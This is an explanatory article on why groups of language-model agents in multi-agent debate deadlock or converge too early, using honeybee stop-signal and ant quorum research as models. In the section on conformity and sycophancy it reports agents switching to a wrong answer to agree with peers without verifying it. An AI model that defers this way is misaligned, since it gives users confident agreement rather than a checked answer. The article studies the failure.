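# Deadlock and Premature Convergence in Groups of Language Models

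## Two ways a group decision can fail

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it. An agent is a running copy of such a model with a task and often a role. Developers sometimes give several agents the same question, let them read one another's answers, and take a single answer from the group. Such a group can fail by never settling on an answer, or by settling early on one that no agent has properly checked. Biologists have long studied both failures in honeybees and ants, which also choose without a leader, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

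Take five agents and a question with two possible answers, A and B, of which A is correct. A round is one cycle in which every agent reads the others' messages and answers again (in round 1 there is nothing to read yet). Here are three invented runs:

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays split | A A A B B | A A A B B | A A A B B | A A A B B |
| Keeps switching | A A A B B | A A B B B | A A A B B | A A B B B |
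| Wrong majority wins | A A B B B | B B B B B | B B B B B | B B B B B |

Nobody moves in the top row. This is deadlock, in which a group stays split or stalled and reaches no decision. *Consensus or Deadlock?* (McCreery, Correll and colleagues, 2016) uses the word for animal groups in which roughly equal numbers line up behind each choice.

In the middle row, the third agent changes its answer every round. Each change is a flip, and repeated flipping is oscillation. The group is still undecided, and the outcome now depends on when the discussion ends. A majority count gives A after round 3 and B after round 4.

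The bottom row shows premature convergence, which is agreement reached before the group has weighed the available evidence. Two agents had the right answer, and perhaps good reasons for it, but both switched to B after one exchange. Suppose someone gives the group a calculation that proves A in round 3. If the agents check it and switch to A, the group has recovered. If they stay at B because everyone else is there, the group is in lock-in, where agreement sustains itself and later evidence no longer changes it.

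Which failure is worse depends on the setting. McCreery and colleagues note that a split decision about a nest site can kill a honeybee colony. But in the simulations in *The wisdom of stalemates* (2020), stalemates occurred mostly where the majority would have chosen wrongly, so groups that could fail to decide were more accurate when they did decide. A stalled debate is also easy to notice, and a developer can pass the question to a person. Premature convergence is harder to notice because agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a correct one.

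### Positive and negative feedback

Positive feedback means that support for an option leads to more support for it. In an insect colony, this happens through recruitment, in which an option's supporters win over uncommitted members (those who currently support no option). The new supporters can then recruit others. Negative feedback reduces support. An option's supporters may lose interest over time, or a rival option's supporters may stop them from promoting it, as honeybees do with a stop signal.

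McCreery and colleagues worked out a small case in full. They modelled 20 ants hauling an object that can go left or right. Each ant pulls left, pulls right, or has let go. Ants that let go at a constant rate did not break deadlocks. Nor did ants that could sense whether the group was pulling together but not whether they themselves were helping. Deadlocks broke only when ants gave up more readily on finding themselves against the majority. Under that rule an ant pulling right gives up at the rate

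*b*₁ / (1 + e^(−*b*₂(*N*_L − *N*_R)))

where *N*_L and *N*_R are the numbers pulling each way, *b*₁ is the highest possible giving-up rate, and *b*₂ sets how sharply ants respond to the difference. The formula for ants pulling left swaps the two numbers. With *b*₁ = 2 and *b*₂ = 0.5, an even split puts both sides at a rate of 1. If eight ants pull left and six pull right, the rate on the right rises to about 1.46 and the rate on the left drops to about 0.54. A lead of two therefore makes the smaller side let go almost three times as fast, which widens the lead. One rule supplies both kinds of feedback.

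The two directions in that model were equally good, so amplifying a chance lead did the ants no harm. When one option is better, the same mechanism can amplify a chance lead for the worse one. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (2012), a review of studies on insects and other invertebrates, describes positive feedback as an amplifier of random fluctuations. Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli (2014), in *Collective decision-making in microbes*, warn that strong positive feedback can quickly build support for whichever option the group finds first, while better ones remain undiscovered.

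A fix for one failure can therefore cause the other. Telling the five agents to side with the majority unless they are certain ends the split run at A in round 2, but it is also likely to produce the run that ends at B. If they are told instead to keep their answers until someone points out an error, the wrong majority may no longer win, but the group may stay split 3–2 until the rounds run out. In the model that Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) present in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, the chance of picking the best option peaks at an intermediate feedback strength. That strength depends on the number of options, so a setting that works for two answers may be wrong for five.

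Negative feedback is harder to place on this scale because it can help with either failure, depending on which option loses support and when. Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli write that it can slow an early rush to agreement and can also break ties, by making support for the less popular of two close options fall faster.

### How a debate runs

Most groups of language models that decide together use some version of multi-agent debate. The procedure goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and the usual steps are these:

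1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
2. A controlling program sends every agent the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again, and may keep its answer or flip.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a fixed number of rounds or finds enough agreement.
5. The program turns the last set of answers into one decision, by a vote or by declaring a consensus.

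Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds on gpt-3.5-turbo. That model is now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are of little use for judging current systems, but their procedure is still used almost unchanged. They also saw early signs of both failures. Debates usually converged, but nothing guaranteed it, and some converged on a wrong answer. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, as one would expect from reducing positive feedback.

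In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues typically used three, five or seven agents and allowed up to five rounds. The agents also reported their confidence from 0 to 100. A judge model decided whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. If the agents still disagreed after the last round, a moderator model picked the answer.

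The agents reach their answers separately only in round 1, which affects how reliable a majority vote is. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five independent agents who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous. Copies of the same model may not be fully independent even in round 1, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

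### Majority vote, consensus and quorum

A 3–2 split is a deadlock under some rules and a finished decision under others. In a majority vote, the agents talk for a set time and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Under a consensus rule, they keep talking until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared both types of rule on Llama 3 models, with consensus requiring more than 50%, more than 66%, or all of the agents to agree. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Most of that gap exists because agents under the voting rules had to talk for three rounds before they could vote.

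Voting does not rule out deadlock either. Kaesberg and colleagues had tied groups debate for another round and vote again. Under approval voting, where an agent may vote for any number of answers, 59% of debates still ended with no decision. The agents tended to approve every answer, so the answers tied. Their agreeableness caused deadlock here, though it might be expected to cause premature convergence.

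In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined the rules. Their consensus groups had to be unanimous, but to prevent deadlock, a two-thirds majority was enough if they ran out of turns. On 264 legal questions, this consensus rule beat voting with two larger Qwen3 models (88.5% to 84.8% with the 30-billion-parameter version). Voting did better with two 8-billion-parameter models, by 89.4% to 87.2% on Qwen3 and 68.5% to 64.5% on Llama 3.1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small models' result to premature convergence under pressure to agree. That's plausible, but the gaps are a few points over three runs, and we can't tell from accuracy alone why the agents agreed.

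A quorum is the number or share of supporters at which a group commits to an option. In human meetings, the word instead means the minimum attendance for a valid decision. Members of an animal group can respond to a quorum without a vote, while others are still searching. *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals* (Ward, Krause and Sumpter, 2012) defines a quorum response as a steep rise in the probability that a member will do something once a threshold number of groupmates are already doing it.

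The threshold need not be half. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, treat simple majority as a special case and examine when it fails. Suppose each agent in a large group checks programs for a serious bug, and flags 90% of the faulty ones but also 60% of the sound ones. A majority will then flag nearly every sound program. A quorum of 75% separates the two cases, because about 90% of agents flag each faulty program and about 60% flag each sound one. In general, the quorum *q* should satisfy 1 − *a*₋ < *q* < *a*₊, where *a*₊ is the chance that an agent correctly says yes and *a*₋ is the chance that it correctly says no. The argument assumes independent judgements, so it applies much better to round 1 of a debate than to round 4.

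Liveness is the property that a procedure eventually produces a decision.

### Conformity and sycophancy

An agent may change its answer because a peer has the better argument, which is the purpose of a debate. It may also change its answer out of conformity, just because other agents give a different one. Or it may do so out of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, here another agent, which doesn't require a majority.

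An experimenter can distinguish sycophancy from conformity by changing how many peers back a wrong answer while keeping their arguments the same. An agent that gives in to one peer as easily as to four looks sycophantic, while an agent that resists one peer but gives in to four is better described as conforming. The two are hard to tell apart from transcripts. Pitre and colleagues used language models to label 3,211 failed debates, which identified 1,053 cases of "social convergence without verification" and one case of sycophancy. But their definition of sycophancy includes deferring to a majority, so the categories overlap, and the difference in counts probably reflects the labelling more than the behaviour of the debating models.

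### Speed and accuracy

Accurate decisions need information, and gathering it takes time. Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli give the example of a colony whose nest is no longer safe as bad weather approaches. The colony can decide faster, but at a higher risk of choosing a poor site. Lowering the quorum has the same effect, because the group commits with fewer supporters. Sumpter and Pratt (2009), in *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, argue that this makes quorums useful, since a group can adjust the threshold to its circumstances and still agree on one choice.

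Debates face the same problem when a program has to decide whether to stop. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. One round later the answers are 13, 17 and 13, so a program that stopped at the first majority would have reported the wrong number. But extra rounds take time. With GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as the agents, groups converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school-level arithmetic problems and 4.1 on competition mathematics, so any fixed limit will be too long for some questions and too short for others.

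Despite the trade-off, quick decisions can be right at least as often as slow ones. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (2026), people who could communicate only by moving around tried to agree on the largest of four sites, and wrong decisions took at least as long as right ones. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups that agreed in round 1 were right 82% of the time, against 46% for groups that needed more rounds. Groups agree faster and are right more often on easy questions, so comparing fast groups with slow ones mostly compares easy questions with hard ones. To detect the trade-off, one has to vary when groups stop on the same questions.

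In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues with Llama 3 and by Nguyen and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to drift down as the number of rounds increased. These are small or older models, but there is a general reason to doubt that more rounds will help. An agent in an extra round usually rereads the same question and arguments, whereas a scout bee can use extra time to inspect another site. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

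## Honeybee swarms and the stop signal

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and they cluster on a branch while some of them look for a new home. The bees fill up with honey before they leave and do not forage again until they have moved in, so they cannot search for long. They must also all move to the same site, because they have only one queen.

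### How a swarm picks a site

The biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino described how a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site in American Scientist in 2006. A swarm may contain 10,000 bees, but only a few hundred, the scouts, help choose the site. Scouts fly out separately and inspect hollows in trees. A good hollow holds more than 20 litres, sits several metres above the ground and has a small entrance facing south.

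A scout that finds an acceptable hole returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to where she started, and repeats. The run's angle gives the direction of the site, and the run's duration gives the distance. One run and return make a circuit, and the number of circuits measures how strongly she is advertising the site.

In a swarm that the researchers filmed in July 1997, scouts danced for 11 sites during 16 hours of activity spread over three days. No site dominated in the first half. In the second half one site gradually pulled ahead, and in the last few hours every dance was for that site.

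Scouts dance longer for better sites. After a first visit to an excellent site, a scout may perform 100 circuits or more, compared with about a dozen for a mediocre one. She then cuts about 15 circuits from her dance each time she returns, until she stops. This decay magnifies the difference in dancing between sites. A scout who starts at 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one who starts at 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a first dance three times as long leads to seven times as many circuits overall. More dancing brings more scouts to the site, and some of them dance for it too.

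A scout that has stopped dancing soon stops visiting her site too. She is then uncommitted and can join another site, although about 80% of these scouts never dance again. Most new supporters are scouts whose own searches found nothing. A recruited scout flies to the site, inspects it herself, and dances only if she also judges it worthwhile, so one scout's mistake does not easily spread.

The swarm commits by quorum, which is reached when about 15 scouts are at one site together. The scouts then go back and signal the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. When researchers put five good nest boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out and delayed the quorum, swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes with one box. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, and by the end of it the dancers have nearly always come to agree. Occasionally they have not,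 and the swarm takes off, fails to fly away, and has to settle again and continue choosing.

The decay of dancing helps prevent such splits. In the computer model that the American Scientist article describes, scouts that lost interest too slowly often built up quorums at several sites at once, while those that lost interest too quickly made it hard to reach a quorum anywhere.

Swarms are good at choosing the best nest site, though not infallible. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms four mediocre 15-litre nest boxes and one 40-litre box on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and therefore few other places for bees to live. Scouts never found the large box first, but swarms chose it in four of five trials. In the remaining trial, the swarm converged prematurely and moved into a small box, because the two scouts that discovered the large one did not dance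 for it and the other bees never learned of it.

### The stop signal

Bees can also silence each other's dances with a stop signal, in which one bee butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for a fraction of a second. The dancer usually carries on at first but becomes more likely to quit as signals accumulate. For some years, researchers thought the decay of dancing was enough to explain how the losing sites dropped out. Earlier studies had found bees using the stop signal against dances for dangerous food sources, but nobody had observed it in house-hunting, according to *House-hunting honey bees shed light*, a University of Bristol statement on the research.

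Seeley, Visscher, Thomas Schlegel and three colleagues looked for the stop signal in honeybee swarms in a study published in 2012. They first recorded dancers on five swarms. On two of the swarms they followed 40 dancers closely, and 23 of them received a total of 109 stop signals. These 23 quit dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal. On the other three swarms the team recorded 525 signals during 109 dances, concentrated near the ends of the dances.

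Long dances did not attract many signals in the middle, as they should have if signals and endings both simply became more likely as a dance went on. This is decent evidence that the signals stop the dancing, but it is observational. The team did not block signals to see whether dances would last longer, and scouts may prefer to signal dancers that are already flagging.

The main experiment took place on Appledore Island with two swarms, one at a time. Each swarm had two identical nest boxes to choose from. Observers painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. At the cluster, the team followed dancers with a microphone and noted the colour of each bee that delivered a stop signal.

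| Stage | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
| After the choice, before take-off | 185 | 210 |

The imbalance in the first row is far larger than the numbers of pink and yellow scouts would produce by chance. Scouts were targeting their rivals. Biologists call this cross-inhibition, in which signals from supporters of one option make supporters of a rival option stop promoting it. In the second row, scouts instead signalled dancers of both colours in proportion to their numbers. The team explains this as a general halt to dancing, which brings the scouts back to the cluster in time for the flight.

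Two more swarms had only one box. If the signal exists to suppress a rival, dancers without a rival should receive it less often, and they did while the swarm was choosing. In that period, 26% of 38 dancers in the one-box swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the two-box swarms. After the choice, the figures were 86% and 77%. Researchers don't know how a scout recognises a rival. She may read the location from the dance or smell the site on the dancer. She probably doesn't rely on the paint, since scouts in the first five swarms had no paint and still gave stop signals.

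Only two swarms faced a choice of boxes, both on the same island. The 237 signals from the choosing stage came from dozens of bees, and the pattern held in both swarms, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But two swarms are a small sample for estimating how strongly honeybees in general inhibit each other. The experiment also could not show that a swarm without stop signals would get stuck, so the team used mathematical models to examine that question.

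In all three models compared, scouts can discover a site, recruit others to it and lose interest in it. The models differ in what a scout does to other committed scouts.

| Model | Effect of a signal | Result with two equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | A supporter of the other site changes sides at once | Deadlock, if scouts lose interest at even a tiny rate |
| Indiscriminate stop signals | Any dancer, including one for the sender's own site, may become uncommitted | Deadlock |
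| Targeted stop signals | A dancer for the other site may become uncommitted | Deadlock if signals are rare, and a random choice of one site if they are frequent enough |

Only the last of these both matches the paint marks and breaks the tie.

### The threshold for breaking a tie

The targeted model is simple enough to solve by hand. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed it in detail. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the shares of scouts that support sites A and B, and *u* the uncommitted share, so that *u* = 1 − *x*_A − *x*_B. For two equally good sites, and leaving out random noise, the shares change as follows:

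d*x*_A/d*t* = γ*u* − α*x*_A + ρ*x*_A*u* − σ*x*_A*x*_B

d*x*_B/d*t* = γ*u* − α*x*_B + ρ*x*_B*u* − σ*x*_A*x*_B

Each term is something that scouts do:

- γ*u* is discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find the site by themselves.
- α*x*_A is abandonment, in which supporters lose interest.
- ρ*x*_A*u* is recruitment. It needs a supporter and an uncommitted scout, so it depends on both shares.
- σ*x*_A*x*_B is cross-inhibition. It needs a supporter of each site, and σ sets how strong it is.

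Scouts are faster to find and recruit to a good site, and slower to abandon it. Pais and colleagues therefore set γ = ρ = *v* and α = 1/*v*, where *v* is the value of the site on an abstract scale. The strength of the stop signal, σ, does not depend on *v*.

To see whether a small lead for A will grow, subtract the second equation from the first:

d(*x*_A − *x*_B)/d*t* = (*vu* − 1/*v*)(*x*_A − *x*_B)

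The stop-signal terms cancel because stop signals remove scouts from both sides at the same rate, so only recruitment and abandonment change the lead. The lead grows if the recruitment rate, *vu*, is greater than the abandonment rate, 1/*v*, so the uncommitted share, *u*, must be above 1/*v*². If it is below that, the lead shrinks and the group returns to an even split.

Stop signals matter because they raise *u*. The critical strength is the one at which an even split leaves exactly 1/*v*² of the scouts uncommitted. Each site then has a share *x* = (*v*² − 1)/(2*v*²). At an even split the shares are not changing, so

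*vu* − *x*/*v* + *vxu* − σ*x*² = 0

With *u* = 1/*v*², the two middle terms cancel and the first equals 1/*v*. That leaves 1/*v* = σ*x*², and therefore

σ* = 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)²

For *v* = 2, the uncommitted share has to reach 0.25 and σ* is about 3.56. For *v* = 5, it only has to reach 0.04 and σ* is about 0.87. Solving the equations for *v* = 2 at several strengths gives this:

| σ | Support for each site at an even split | Uncommitted | A small lead |
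|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 8% | shrinks |
| 2 | 41% | 19% | shrinks |
| 3.56 | 37.5% | 25% | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 5 | 35% | 29% | grows until the sites have about 58% and 17% |

Below the threshold, the even split is the only stable state. Above it, the even split is unstable, and there are two stable states, one in which A leads and one in which B does. This change is called a pitchfork bifurcation because, on a graph, the single line of stable states divides into two prongs.

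Suppose 100 scouts are choosing between two sites of value 2, with 36 committed to A, 34 to B and 30 uncommitted. A gains 21.6 scouts per unit of time through recruitment and loses 18 to abandonment, for a net gain of 3.6. B gains 20.4 and loses 17, for a net gain of 3.4. Discovery and stop signals affect both sites equally, so A's lead widens. If there are instead 41 scouts for A, 39 for B and 20 uncommitted, abandonment exceeds recruitment at both sites. A then loses more scouts than B because its group is larger, so its lead narrows.

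So stop signals help the leader indirectly. They return scouts from both sides to the uncommitted pool, and recruitment from that pool turns a small lead into a large one. The same algebra shows why the other two kinds of signal fail. If direct switching replaces the stop signals in these equations, equal numbers of scouts switch each way and none join the pool, which is the σ = 0 row of the table. Indiscriminate signals refill the pool, but scouts then also stop dancers for their own site, and the larger group loses more scouts this way. At an even split, that extra loss outweighs recruitment however strong the signals are.

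If this is why cross-inhibition works, a group that copies it needs an uncommitted state. A debate has no such state if every language model must answer in every round.

A swarm can pass the threshold and still not reach a decision. A site with 58% of the scouts has a clear lead, but the swarm can't commit to it if the quorum is higher. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, note that signalling has to be strong enough to carry the leading group past the quorum. They add that the model assumes a well-mixed population, in which any scout can meet any other. The model therefore can't be applied directly to groups whose members hear only from certain neighbours.

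The choice between equal sites is random, as it was for the ants hauling an object. Whichever group happens to be slightly larger wins.

### Waiting for a better site

A swarm that has found two poor sites may do best to choose neither for now. The formula for σ* allows for this by giving a higher threshold for poor sites than for good ones. At σ = 2, a swarm stays deadlocked between two sites of value 2, but if both sites have value 5, one of them ends up with about 84% of the scouts. Pais and colleagues call this value-sensitive decision-making.

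Deadlock is useful here because it leaves some scouts uncommitted and free to keep looking. In one simulation by Pais and colleagues, two equally poor sites stayed tied until a better third site appeared, which the swarm then chose. The researchers compare this with the swarms that passed over four mediocre boxes for a large one found later. The comparison is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that deadlock was responsible. Older models without this kind of deadlock allow the same outcome, because scouts recruit so slowly to poor sites that a good site found later can still overtake them.

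The swarm can't wait indefinitely because its honey is running out, so Pais and colleagues suggest that σ could rise over time. As it rises, the group accepts sites of lower value. The deadlock between two sites of value 2 ends when σ passes 3.56, and between two sites of value 1.5 when it passes 8.64. A simulated swarm with a slowly rising σ broke its deadlock this way. The rule is attractive because the group holds out for a good site while it has time and accepts a poor one when time runs short. The 2012 experiment was not designed to test whether real scouts signal more as the hours pass.

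### When one site is slightly better

With unequal sites and weak cross-inhibition, the model has a single stable state, which favours the better site but may not favour it enough to reach a quorum. Increasing σ strengthens the lead of the better site, with no drawback until σ reaches a critical value. At that value, a second stable state appears in which the worse site leads, a change known as a saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond it, the worse site can win if chance gives it an early advantage.

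In the analysis by Pais and colleagues, the better of two sites is the only possible winner when the difference in their values is large enough. The required difference grows roughly in proportion to the sites' average value, and it grows faster when cross-inhibition (σ) is stronger. Strong cross-inhibition therefore helps a group settle quickly but makes it less able to tell similar options apart.

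The equations above assume that the effect of stop signals is proportional to the number of scouts sending them, but real dancers seem to ignore a few signals and quit after many. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2024) built this into a similar model, with two sites of quality 9 and 10. Stop signals had little effect until about 30% of the scouts were sending them. These swarms reached fuller agreement faster than those in the proportional version but picked the better site less reliably, especially when the effect rose sharply at that threshold. Scouts for whichever site passed 30% first began to suppress support for the other, even if the other was better.

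March-Pons and colleagues argue that this may be a worthwhile trade-off when the options are so close in quality. That is probably true for nests, because a swarm that moves into the second-best site still gets most of the benefit of the best one. The argument is much weaker for a group of language models answering an arithmetic question, because the second-best answer is wrong.

### More than two sites

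Swarms often consider ten or more sites, and results for two do not carry over automatically. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, proved that, with the rates that Pais and colleagues used, the model can't break a tie among three equally good sites at any strength of cross-inhibition. Subtracting the equations again shows what goes wrong. With a third site C, A's lead over B changes at the rate

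*vu* − 1/*v* − σ*x*_C

per unit of lead. Supporters of C send stop signals to both A and B, and the larger of the two loses more scouts to them. Stronger signals still enlarge the uncommitted pool, but they also enlarge this loss, and at an even three-way split the total is always negative.

Reina and colleagues therefore changed the rates. Scouts from better sites now send more stop signals, just as they do more recruiting. A new quantity, *r*, is the strength of signalling of both kinds relative to what scouts do alone, which is discovering and abandoning sites. For *N* sites of equal value *v*, there are two thresholds:

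*r*₁ = *N* − 2 + 1/*v*² + 2√(2*N* − 3)/*v*

*r*₂ = *N*² − 3*N* + 2 + 1/*v*² + ((*N* − 1)/*v*)√(4 + *v*²(*N* − 2)²)

Below *r*₁ the group stays split. Above *r*₂ a split can't last. In between, both outcomes are stable, so the group remains deadlocked unless chance gives one site a large enough lead. For sites of value 5 the formulas give:

| Number of equal sites | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
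| 3 | 1.73 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 24.1 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 60.1 |

The signalling needed to rule out deadlock rises roughly with the square of the number of sites, and going from three sites to seven takes about 14 times as much. Reina and colleagues conclude that a swarm can compare only a limited number of equal options at once. They add that a wild swarm will rarely find many equally excellent sites. More often, it finds one good site and several worse ones, and the best amount of signalling then grows only in proportion to the number of sites.

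Stronger stop signalling helps a swarm break a deadlock but makes it more likely to settle on a worse site. If the best of three sites is twice as good as the others, weak signalling guarantees that the swarm picks it, while strong signalling can send the swarm to one of the others. If the other sites are 97% as good, no level of signalling guarantees the best one, but breaking the tie matters more than picking the best site.

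For cases in between, Reina and colleagues recommend starting with a low *r* and increasing it gradually. In their example, the inferior sites are 90% as good as the best one. A swarm that starts with *r* above about 2.1 may settle on a worse site by chance. A swarm that starts lower first comes to favour the best site slightly, with less than half the scouts committed to it, and this lead grows as *r* rises. In practice, the scouts search independently first and persuade each other later. Field observers have reported that recruitment falls over time when the choice is easy and rises when it is hard, for instance with five equal nests. This roughly fits the strategy, although Reina and colleagues leave open whether their model explains it.

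These results describe swarms so large that chance averages out. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, simulated finite swarms, mostly with 500 scouts. Decision time rose exponentially with the number of sites. More signalling shortened it but made similar sites harder to distinguish. Smaller swarms also needed a bigger difference between sites to choose correctly, because random fluctuations are larger in a small group. Reina and colleagues stress that these predictions about honeybees still need empirical tests. Debates between language models have only a handful of agents, so chance should affect them much more, if they follow similar dynamics at all.

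### When the better option changes

Nest sites change little from day to day, so house-hunting shows little about whether a swarm could change its mind. The equations suggest that it might have difficulty doing so. Pais and colleagues slowly varied the difference between two options, favouring first one and then the other. The group kept its original choice well after the other option had become better, and switched only when the gap was large. The same thing happened in the other direction. This dependence on past states is called hysteresis, and the group is in lock-in while the gap is too small to cause a switch.

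Food sources do change in quality. In *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (2019), Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick modelled a colony with two feeders, one twice as good as the other, that swapped quality at regular intervals. They compared the three kinds of signal from the 2012 models with self-inhibition, in which bees stop others that use the same feeder. They tuned each version to collect as much food as possible.

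Direct switching did best in most conditions, though self-inhibition was slightly ahead when the feeders swapped very quickly. When swaps were 100 minutes apart, targeted stop signals did about as well as either, and only indiscriminate signals were clearly worse. But strong targeted signals could keep the colony stuck at what was now the worse feeder after a swap, because the many bees there kept stopping the few that had found the better one.

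The advantage of direct switching is that a bee goes straight from one feeder to the other, without waiting idle for another bee to recruit her. As Bidari and colleagues describe the rule, bees at the better feeder convert bees at the worse one, which generously assumes that the bees can tell which feeder is better. Strong recruitment tended to hurt because it kept bees crowding to a feeder after the food there had declined.

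This nearly reverses the ranking for nest sites. Direct switching leaves a swarm deadlocked between two equal sites, but it helps a colony adapt best when the options differ and keep changing. Strong targeted signals break the deadlock but can then keep the group from switching when the options change. Foraging differs from choosing a nest site because a colony can feed from two places at once, so it never has to reach full agreement. Chance fluctuations might also free a real colony from a poor feeder. Bidari and colleagues cite observations of scouts that switched their dancing directly from one nest site to another, but such switches seem to be rare, and the sites in those experiments did not change. Nobody yet knows whether bees switch directly more often when food sources keep changing.

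## House-hunting ants and the quorum threshold

A honeybee swarm prepares to fly once about 15 scouts are at one site together. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also use a quorum when they move nests, and their colonies are small enough to study ant by ant. Most of the research on them concerns *Temnothorax albipennis*, which older papers call *Leptothorax albipennis*. For *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, researchers kept colonies of 80 to 200 workers in flat artificial nests and attached a radio tag half a millimetre across to every worker.

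### How a colony moves

Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, found that only a third of the workers recruit others during a given move. One of these active ants, a scout, goes through three steps:

1. She finds a possible nest and inspects it alone.
2. If she accepts it, she goes home and leads one other scout all the way there, which biologists call a tandem run. The follower inspects the site too, and may then lead tandem runs of her own.
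3. Once she finds enough nestmates at the site, she stops leading scouts there and starts carrying the passive majority of the colony to it, one ant at a time.

Carrying moves ants three times as fast as tandem running. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003), which compares the ants with honeybees, reports that a quorum of about 9 to 17 ants triggers carrying. After the switch to carrying, scouts still lead a few tandem runs, but in the opposite direction, to bring other recruiters back to the old nest.

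Few scouts see more than one site, so the colony can't rely on them to compare sites. It can rely on timing instead, because scouts that find a better site start tandem runs sooner. Suppose that the number of scouts doubles every 10 minutes at a good site and every 20 minutes at a poor one, starting from one scout at each. With a quorum of 10, the ants start carrying nestmates to the good site after 33 minutes, when the poor site has only three scouts. The poor site takes 66 minutes to reach the quorum, so it can win only if the ants found it more than 33 minutes before the good one.

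A colony can therefore appear to compare sites even when most of its ants have not. Pratt (2005) found in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* that colonies of a related species rejected a mediocre site when a good one was available but accepted it when the alternative was worse.

### How an insect senses a quorum

An ant judges whether a site has reached a quorum by how often she bumps into nestmates, rather than by counting them. *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, 2005) showed this in two ways. When scouts in a crowded site could not touch their nestmates, they led tandem runs, as they would to an empty nest. In a smaller site, where the same number of ants met more often, scouts started carrying nestmates at a lower population but at the same rate of encounters. Once an ant had switched to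 carrying, her visits to the site became about two minutes shorter, and those two minutes may be the time she needs to detect a quorum.

An encounter rate measures crowding, so a cramped site can reach the quorum with fewer supporters. In *Colony size affects collective decision making*, researchers split colonies and found that the smaller groups used a proportionately lower quorum. Crowding at the new site can't fully explain this, because an ant couldn't learn her colony's size from that site alone. The researchers suggest that ants may judge the population of the new nest relative to that of the old one.

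There is good evidence that honeybees sense a quorum, but how they do it is still unclear. Sight, smell and touch are all possible. Seeley and Visscher watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes with glass walls, which let observers count the bees inside. Before take-off, scouts make a high-pitched signal called piping, which tells the other bees to warm up. Seeley and Visscher wanted to know whether scouts start piping when the dancers at the cluster agree on a site or when a crowd gathers at one of the sites.

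Agreement among the dancing bees was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to start. In one swarm, piping started while the dances were almost evenly divided between the boxes. In another, nearly every dance was for the same box throughout, yet piping started only when about 20 bees were at that box, stopped when the number fell to about 10, and started again when it recovered. Across the four swarms, piping always began after at least 10 to 15 bees had gathered at a box.

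That result is a correlation, since nobody controlled the number of bees. The experiment with five adjacent nest boxes provides causal evidence. It more than doubled the time swarms took to leave, and all four swarms were slower with five boxes than with one. In one trial that American Scientist describes, no box ever held more than 10 scouts at once, and strong piping began after 244 minutes of dancing instead of 79.

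### Shallow and steep responses

Sumpter and Pratt's 2009 review, *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, puts quorums at the centre of how animal groups reach fast and accurate decisions. A common formula for a quorum response is

*p*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ / (*x*ᵏ + *T*ᵏ)

where *x* is the number of nestmates already committed to a site, *T* is the number at which the chance of joining them is one half, and *k* is the steepness. For *T* = 10, *x* = 5 and *k* = 4, this gives 625 / (625 + 10,000), or about 0.06.

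| Nestmates already committed | Chance of joining, *k* = 1 | Chance of joining, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
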